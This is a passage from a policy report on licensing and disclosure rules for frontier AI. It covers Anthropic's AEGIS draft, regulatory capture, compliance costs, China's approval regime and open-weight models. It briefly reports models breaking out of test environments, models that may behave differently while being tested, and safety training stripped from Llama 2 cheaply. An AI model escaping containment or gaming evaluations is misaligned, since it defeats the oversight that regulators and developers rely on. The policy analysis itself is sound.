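The harshest criticism of the AEGIS draft came from people who want strong AI safety laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for California's SB 53, objected to two clauses in combination. One appears intended to stop states and their courts from suspending a model. The other would require Commerce to show a federal judge that nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin concluded that the public would be less protected than it is now, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

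Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with government-licensed evaluators. He could see a case for weaker emergency powers if a president might use them against a company the president disliked, but he saw no case for leaving auditors unlicensed, because they would compete to sell developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

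Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wants. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and would not limit anyone's liability. He argued that a court should apply a meaningful standard before halting a model, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed to two additions since June, one allowing a judge to halt a company's internal use of a model and another requiring developers to report a model that broke out of its test environment and reached outside systems.

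Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes and rejects this defence. Cimino had compared the court procedure to the one for urgent workplace hazards. Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters cannot be undone, so the government should stop a model first and argue afterwards.

Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The day before Politico's story, it had taken a different position in California, writing to Governor Newsom that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model posing a "serious risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. That is a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe, and if Calvin reads the federal draft correctly, California could not have used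 such a power.

Amodei went much further on 30 November. He proposed compulsory testing that could block a model, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Companies could not train more capable models unless their safeguards kept pace. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thought the plan was too weak and called for a ban on AI that people cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

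### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to get a favourable rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to fight over. A reader of Stigler would be suspicious of any developer that asks for licensing.

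A rule that helps a company may still be a good rule, and Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss think people allege capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they say an accuser must explain what the public interest required, show that the rule or its enforcement moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

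An established developer might want Congress to pass a strict approval requirement that it can afford to meet and newcomers cannot, or a weak rule that satisfies voters and leaves it free to release what it likes. Carpenter calls industry's weakening of rules "corrosive" capture.

Research on AI policy suggests that capture is more likely to produce weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies would secure weak regulation, no regulation or regulation with distorted priorities. Fifteen described companies shaping which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are opinions rather than measurements of influence, but documents support some of them. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European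 officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk.

The table applies both worries to each plan.

| Proposal | Could it keep rivals out? | Could it leave large developers unrestrained? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Unlikely, because nobody could refuse a release | Yes, because the testing office only advises |
| Anthropic's June framework | Somewhat, though small companies would be exempt | Somewhat, because the agency could act only on listed failures |
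| AEGIS draft | Unlikely | Yes, because a halt would require proof of an imminent catastrophe |
| Hassabis's standards body | Yes, if established developers shaped a compulsory test | Possibly, because the same developers would pay for it |
| Amodei's November principles | Possibly, because newcomers would need costly safeguards before training | Unlikely, if Congress enacted all of them |

The AEGIS draft comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because Anthropic's own June framework provides a benchmark for it. The framework opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, noted that the October draft was weaker than the framework and overrode state law anyway. But Congress has not adopted the draft, so no rule has changed yet. Anthropic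 also had a legitimate reason to fear executive power, having lost its newest models to a government order in June. That fear and its commercial interest both favour a high bar for halting models, so outsiders cannot tell which of them led to the draft's clause on halting.

Of the developers' proposals, Hassabis's carries the greatest risk of excluding rivals. He exempts only models that are not at the frontier, so a start-up that built a frontier model would have to pass the tests. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* is therefore wrong to say that he avoids the charge of capture by exempting start-ups. Established developers would also help write the first tests, though he would later have the testing body design secret tests of its own, which would reduce their advantage.

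In 1994 two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found from price data that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, which kept the dealers' margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had been too close to the dealers to police them, and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. Because outsiders discovered the pattern, the case suggests that an industry-funded regulator needs to publish enough for others to check its work. FINRA now has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas an AI body would depend on about five developers.

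### Who chooses and pays the inspector

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, relies heavily on the companies it regulates. In 2009 it began letting Boeing run a unit of Boeing employees who checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

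The plans included work on software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command and that helped cause both crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the test, but it found no evidence that they told the agency. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

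This was partly due to a shortage of staff. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A law that Boeing had lobbied for, passed in October 2018, is better evidence of capture because it pushed the FAA to delegate more. But the FAA had approved the 737 MAX in 2017, so that law cannot have caused the failure. Congress reversed course in 2020 and required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf.

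The AI proposals call for outside evaluators instead of the developer's own staff. This is an improvement, but an outsider paid by the developer can also be lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a new system. An official assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

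Anthropic's June framework similarly suggested a common industry fund to pay evaluators, official ratings of their work and random assignment in high-stakes cases, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. The October draft let developers pay evaluators directly, and Cimino said the company was still considering how to prevent shopping. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether evaluators were independent, but a report would come too late to prevent any lenient evaluations it covered.

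### Disclosure rules can be captured too

A regulator that only collects documents cannot grant or refuse permission, but companies still care what the documents must contain. In 1993 the private board that writes American accounting standards proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Technology companies lobbied hard against the proposal. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it, and the board settled for having companies disclose the figure in the notes to their accounts. It did not require the expense until 2004, after the Enron scandal. By Carpenter and Moss's test this is a strong case of capture, because the board had stated what investors needed, the companies campaigned openly against the proposal, and the rule changed.

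In AI, the definition of a reportable incident is an obvious target for capture, since California's may be too narrow to cover the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's draft borrowed California's thresholds for casualties and damage. A compromise in one state's law can therefore become the starting point for a national law without new lobbying.

Capturing a disclosure rule does less direct damage to competition than capturing a licensing rule, since nobody can use a disclosure rule to block a rival's model. But it is harder to detect, because a company that loses a licence will complain publicly, while few people will notice that a question was left off a form. A disclosure law can limit this problem by letting an agency add questions without new legislation, though the agency also needs protection from the companies' influence.

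### What compliance costs a newcomer

If a new rule cost every frontier developer $20 million a year for evaluators, security staff and lawyers, it would take up 0.2 percent of a $10 billion annual budget and 20 percent of a $100 million one. The smaller developer would have to cut research or raise more money, and investors may not want to pay for compliance before the company has a product.

A size threshold limits this burden. If complying with a rule costs $20 million and the rule applies only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, the cost is always less than 2 percent of a company's spending. A $2 billion threshold would lower that limit to 1 percent. The table applies different thresholds to three hypothetical developers.

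| | Start-up | Well-funded newcomer | Established developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $100 million | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly revenue | None | $40 million | $8 billion |
| Largest model, in operations | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| $20 million as a share of budget | 20% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Covered above 10²⁶ operations? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covered above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue? | No | No | Yes |
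| Covered by Anthropic's June framework? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covered by Hassabis's ability test? | If its model scores well | If its model scores well | If its model scores well |

Anthropic's test of revenue or spending covers the well-funded newcomer, which escapes a revenue test. Only an ability test could reach the start-up.

The cost depends on what the law demands, and few published estimates concern frontier models. When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that developers report regularly on large training runs, it expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million for the whole industry. For ordinary "high-risk" products such as hiring software, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its AI law would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent.

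Compulsory audits cost more, and they burden small companies most. After Congress tightened auditing rules in 2002, the Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, compared with 13 cents for the largest. Congress later exempted small companies from the most expensive requirement. Feng Gao and colleagues (2009) found signs that some companies invested less to stay below the size threshold.

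Licensing seems to deter entry in other industries, though often by less than critics claim. The number of new American banks, which need a charter to open, fell from more than 100 a year to almost none after the 2008 financial crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich (2016) estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without new regulation, because low interest rates had made banking less profitable. In medical devices, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited 7.2 months longer than those that followed, and that small firms were less likely to go first. Approvals were much quicker once the FDA published clear guidelines, so a vague licensing standard may hurt newcomers more than a strict but clear one.

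Rules that don't require a licence can also discourage entry. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that app launches on Google's store fell by half after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. Apps are cheap to make and many developers make them, so the result may not apply to companies that spend billions on a model.

### When a small firm builds a dangerous model

A harm is just as bad for its victims when the developer is small. In this report's invented example, a gate prevents $400 million more expected harm per model than disclosure does, if 5 percent of models are dangerous. At that rate, exempting a start-up to save $20 million would not be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile only if the chance that the start-up's model was dangerous were below 0.25 percent, or one in 400. If the review also delayed the model by a month, at the $95 million cost given earlier, the break-even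 chance would rise to about 1.4 percent.

Most start-ups' models are probably much safer than frontier models, because the dangerous abilities they have are already available from larger companies. But the gap closes quickly. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵, the minimum in Anthropic's framework, in a little over two years. Specialised models may need far less. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

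With a cheap screening test, the agency would not have to choose between a full exemption and a full review for small developers. Suppose 20 of them each release a model in a year. Reviewing every model at $20 million each would cost $400 million. If the agency instead ran a standard set of automated tests on each model for $500,000, and two models showed a dangerous ability and needed the full review, the total would be $50 million. The tests would miss some dangers, particularly if a model behaved differently while being tested, so the agency should also repeat them on a random sample of released models.

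The public should pay for the screening, and for the full review if the developer is small. The testing costs the same whoever pays, but a public subsidy removes the barrier to entry and the reason to stay below a threshold. To keep large companies from misusing the subsidy, the law should count a start-up's main investors and partners toward its size. Otherwise an established developer could finance a small firm, train its riskiest model there and release it under the lighter rule.

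## Chinese and open-weight models: can a national license bind?

The American plans described so far would bind only developers within reach of American law, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. China has had its own approval requirement since 2023, and its experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can license AI and still develop it quickly.

### How China approves a chatbot

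Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI covers public services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). A company offering such a service must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators apply the phrase to ordinary chatbots and image generators. The rules exempt research and business tools that the public does not use.

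Scholars have disagreed about whether China's "filing" requirement amounts to licensing. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reviewed official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. A company first makes a routine algorithm filing. If its product is for the public, it must then complete a second, much harder filing, which requires a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions, and accounts that let officials try the model before launch. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes repeatedly. The company cannot launch until officials are satisfied, so the second filing is in effect an approval requirement.

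The tests mainly check content. A draft national standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, as Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would worry regulators anywhere, while others concern what a chatbot may tell people about Chinese politics and history. The draft requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse more than 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to aim for 97 percent because provincial officials often demand more than the standard does.

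The draft does not require testers to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. It also omits a passage from an earlier technical document that told developers to watch for long-term dangers, including models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons. A model could therefore pass the tests even if it were very good at writing malicious software.

China's filings have grown quickly. The regulator had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). That is about 50 new services a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. Another 955 applications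 that only call an approved model had gone through a lighter local registration.

Beijing officials claimed in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by offering companies one-to-one guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, puts it at three to six months, perhaps because its estimate includes preparation. Nobody outside the government knows how many applicants gave up, because the regulator publishes only its acceptances. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and apply again.

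### What the Chinese gate shows

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier under this system, so requiring permission does not by itself prevent fast development. The evidence supports little beyond that. Companies need permission when they open a service to the Chinese public, and until recently they could train a model, use it internally and publish its parameters abroad without permission. Nobody knows how much faster they would have moved without the requirement. Bit Wise suggests that some may launch overseas first or concentrate on business customers while they wait.

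China's standard is also easier to apply than the one American licensing plans need. An official can find out whether a chatbot gives a banned answer by asking it, and a company can usually fix the answer with more training or a filter, though neither removes knowledge the model learned earlier. A regulator worried about biological weapons has to judge what a determined user could get out of the model, which takes more skill and time than checking its answers to a list of questions.

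The lighter registration is worth copying because a company that builds an application on an approved model does not have to repeat the model's review. This keeps costs low for small firms and gives officials fewer cases. Even so, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering reserving the full process for riskier models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

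An American licence can keep a dangerous ability from the public only if people cannot get it elsewhere. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Its May 2026 estimate was about four months, so the gap has narrowed a great deal, though Epoch AI's methods also changed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

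These figures are averages across many tests, so a particular ability may already be available in an open-weight model, as with Kimi K2.7 and the Fable 5 exploit. But the lag may be longer than it looks if open-weight developers train their models to do well on popular tests. Researchers also measure the lag from the closed model's release, and the developer may have been using that model internally for months.

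Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026), quote a security analyst who said that Chinese models were reportedly closing the gap in cyber capability. They also found that Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the cyberattack capabilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the parameters of its newest flagship. The Chinese models that anyone can download may therefore fall further behind even as Chinese developers catch up.

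### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are a computer file. Once thousands of people have copied the file, the developer can't track who has it or what they do with it, and can't turn it off. A court can order the developer to take down the original, but the copies keep working. Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), in *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, write that people can retrain a downloaded model to bring out dangerous abilities for a small fraction of the original computing cost. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

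Running such a model takes far less equipment than training it. A very large model with two trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has enough memory to hold it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a criminal group could run the model for $24 an hour. Ding and Anderson, citing the security company CrowdStrike, report that hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

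### A four-month lag and three lengths of review

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in month 0 and needs a licence to release it. Without that requirement, it would release the model at once and a foreign developer would publish an open-weight equivalent in month 4. The effect of a licence review depends on how the foreign developer builds its equivalent.

If foreign developers progress independently, the open model arrives in month 4 whatever the American regulator does. If they can only copy released American models, it arrives four months after the American release. The reality may also fall between these cases. For example, foreign developers might need eight months to reach the same ability alone but only four with an American model to copy. The open model then arrives in month R + 4 or month 8, whichever is earlier, where R is the length of the review in months.

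| Length of review | American release | Open model, if progress is independent | Open model, if copying saves four months | Open model, if foreign developers can only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Four months | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Ten months | Month 10 | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 14 |

If foreign developers progress independently and release an unrestricted equivalent four months after an American model's review begins, a ten-month review lets attackers use that equivalent for six months before law-abiding Americans can use the licensed model. A four-month review brings both out together. If foreign developers can only copy released American models, the ten-month review delays everyone, and a model that the regulator refuses has no foreign equivalent.

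Independent progress also reduces the licence's value. In the earlier invented example, the gate prevented $400 million more harm per model than disclosure did. If that harm would have been spread evenly over a year, and an open equivalent appears after four months and makes the rest unavoidable, the gate prevents only about $133 million more than disclosure. At $95 million for each month of waiting, a review longer than about six weeks would cost more than it saved. Users may lose less than that after month 4 because they can switch to the open model, but American developers would then lose customers to it.

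### Do foreign developers copy or catch up alone?

Evidence of copying comes mainly from the American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This kind of copying can't start until the American model is available, so a review before release would delay it. Outsiders could not fully check Anthropic's account, and it does not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude.

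DeepSeek's R1 supports the view that Chinese developers can advance independently of American ones. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, which made it hard to imitate. DeepSeek's researchers later described in *Nature* how they had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers, and denied copying OpenAI's reasoning. However, they acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have included text written by other AI systems. OpenAI's release had also shown that the approach worked, which can help a rival even if it copies nothing.

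Theft could make the timing of a release irrelevant. Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, but he cites no case. The documented cases are less serious. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, not a finished model. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's older models. A thief could take a model while its developer waits for a licence, so a long review without strong security might do more harm than good. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret.

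The middle column of the table is probably closest to the truth. Copying seems to save foreign developers time, but R1 suggests they can make much of the progress themselves. In that case, a review of a month or two delays attackers about as long as the public, while a ten-month review delays the public longer than attackers.

### Clouds and commercial users

Congress could extend a licence's reach by barring American cloud companies from running unlicensed models and American businesses from selling products built on them. Foreign developers would then have a commercial reason to apply for a licence. Fist and colleagues proposed a related rule in 2023, under which data centres would check the identity of customers who use large amounts of computing power.

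These rules would work best against companies that already obey the law. A criminal could rent a server in another country or buy one. Regulators would also struggle to tell which model a product contains. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, Rakuten AI 3.0, received support from a government programme, and that people who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. A company that wanted to hide its model's origin could remove such clues.

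The Cyberspace Administration of China requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. A similar American rule would let a hospital or bank check whether its supplier relied on a licensed model. But many start-ups use Chinese models because they are cheap, and a ban would push these start-ups toward the few American companies that could afford a licence. Those companies would then have a reason to lobby for the ban.

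### Chips and training

Controls on chip exports could slow foreign developers directly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had ordered few. He thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind.

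If the controls lengthened the time that foreign developers need to catch up alone from four months to eight, the outcomes would move from the third column of the table to the fourth. A four-month review would then finish before the open model appeared, not at the same time. But the controls do nothing about models already published, and they have not stopped Chinese developers from staying close to the frontier. Homeland Security News Wire argues that open release has worked well for China under these restrictions because it encourages innovation at home and lets Chinese models spread without an export licence.

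An American training licence could not reach a run in China. Washington could block chip sales to companies that reject inspection, as Belfield suggested, but this works only while those companies need American chips. Identifying the runs that matter is also getting harder. Caputo (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) points out that developers increasingly improve models by having them reason longer when they answer, instead of using more computing power in the first stage of training. Rules that count only the computation used in training may miss such gains.

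In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because foreigners could already get comparable weights and controls would have achieved little. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A domestic licensing law could likewise raise its threshold when an equivalent open model appeared, but that would let a foreign developer's decisions set an American safety standard.

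### Beijing's own controls

China may restrict its open models without any American pressure. In July 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The criteria include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking in the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The proposal would not cover access through websites, mobile apps or a company's own online service.

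California and New York use the same 10²⁶ threshold. If Beijing enforced it on open-weight releases, models licensed in America would face much less competition from freely available Chinese ones. But the proposal was still a draft when public consultation closed on 15 November. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping has called for both openness and control, and judges that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Export controls are also meant to keep valuable technology at home, so China could withhold a harmless model and keep using a dangerous one.

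DeepSeek has announced that it may stop publishing the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a risky area unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The risky areas are cybercrime, chemical or biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek writes and applies the test itself, so it could weaken the policy as easily as American developers have weakened theirs.

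### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times.

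After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither statement commits the United States or China to licensing its developers or holding back a model.

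An agreement on open-weight releases would be easier to check than one on training. A secret training run may look like any other use of a data centre, but a government would notice if a leading developer published a powerful model. The two countries could agree, for example, that neither would allow the publication of a model with a specified cyber ability until defenders had used it for some months. France and other countries with capable developers would eventually have to join. The agreement would not cover secret models, and each government would have to trust the other's tests for that ability.

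### A few months for defenders

Supporters of licensing can accept that foreign models will catch up and still want the delay, since defenders can use the time to prepare. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and software companies with early access fix half of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an open equivalent after four months, about six flaws are left. If the companies fix only a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about 41 are left.

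The benefit depends on defenders having the model during the review. A licence that kept it from everyone, as the June order at first did with Mythos 5, would leave all 100 flaws in place. A better licence would apply the waiting period to everyone except vetted defenders, who could use the model from the first day. Under independent progress, each month of waiting after the open model's arrival would then harm ordinary users, but defenders would be no worse equipped than attackers.

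Developers can give defenders a head start without a licensing law. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the model's weights in August 2026. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that do defensive work. A legal waiting period would extend the practice to developers that might otherwise skip it, but only if the law can reach them.

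Four months is enough to fix many programs, but many organisations install fixes late or never. It may also be enough for companies that make DNA to order to update their screening. But it is too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, so the reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### Disclosure across borders

A disclosure law has the same jurisdictional problem as a licence. California would struggle to collect an SB 53 fine from a company with no American assets. The European Commission can fine foreign developers that offer models in the European market, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

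Without a legal duty, Chinese developers have published little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent, according to Actualno. Many of those models were probably too weak to be dangerous, so the figure overstates the problem, but it suggests that American disclosure laws have not made disclosure common worldwide.

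Openness partly makes up for this, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. A government can therefore write the missing safety report without the developer's help. Ding and Anderson report that the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and that the model broke out of its test environment. Foreign governments cannot test a closed American model this way unless its developer gives them access.

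Disclosure requirements also do less harm than licensing when other countries have no similar rules. Waiting ten months for a licence may give foreign rivals six extra months to catch up, while publishing a report and releasing the model on schedule gives them none. Software companies and laboratories in any country can learn about a new danger from the report, even if their own governments require nothing. The report cannot protect them from a foreign model that nobody has tested, so governments would need enough evaluators to examine important open-weight releases within days.
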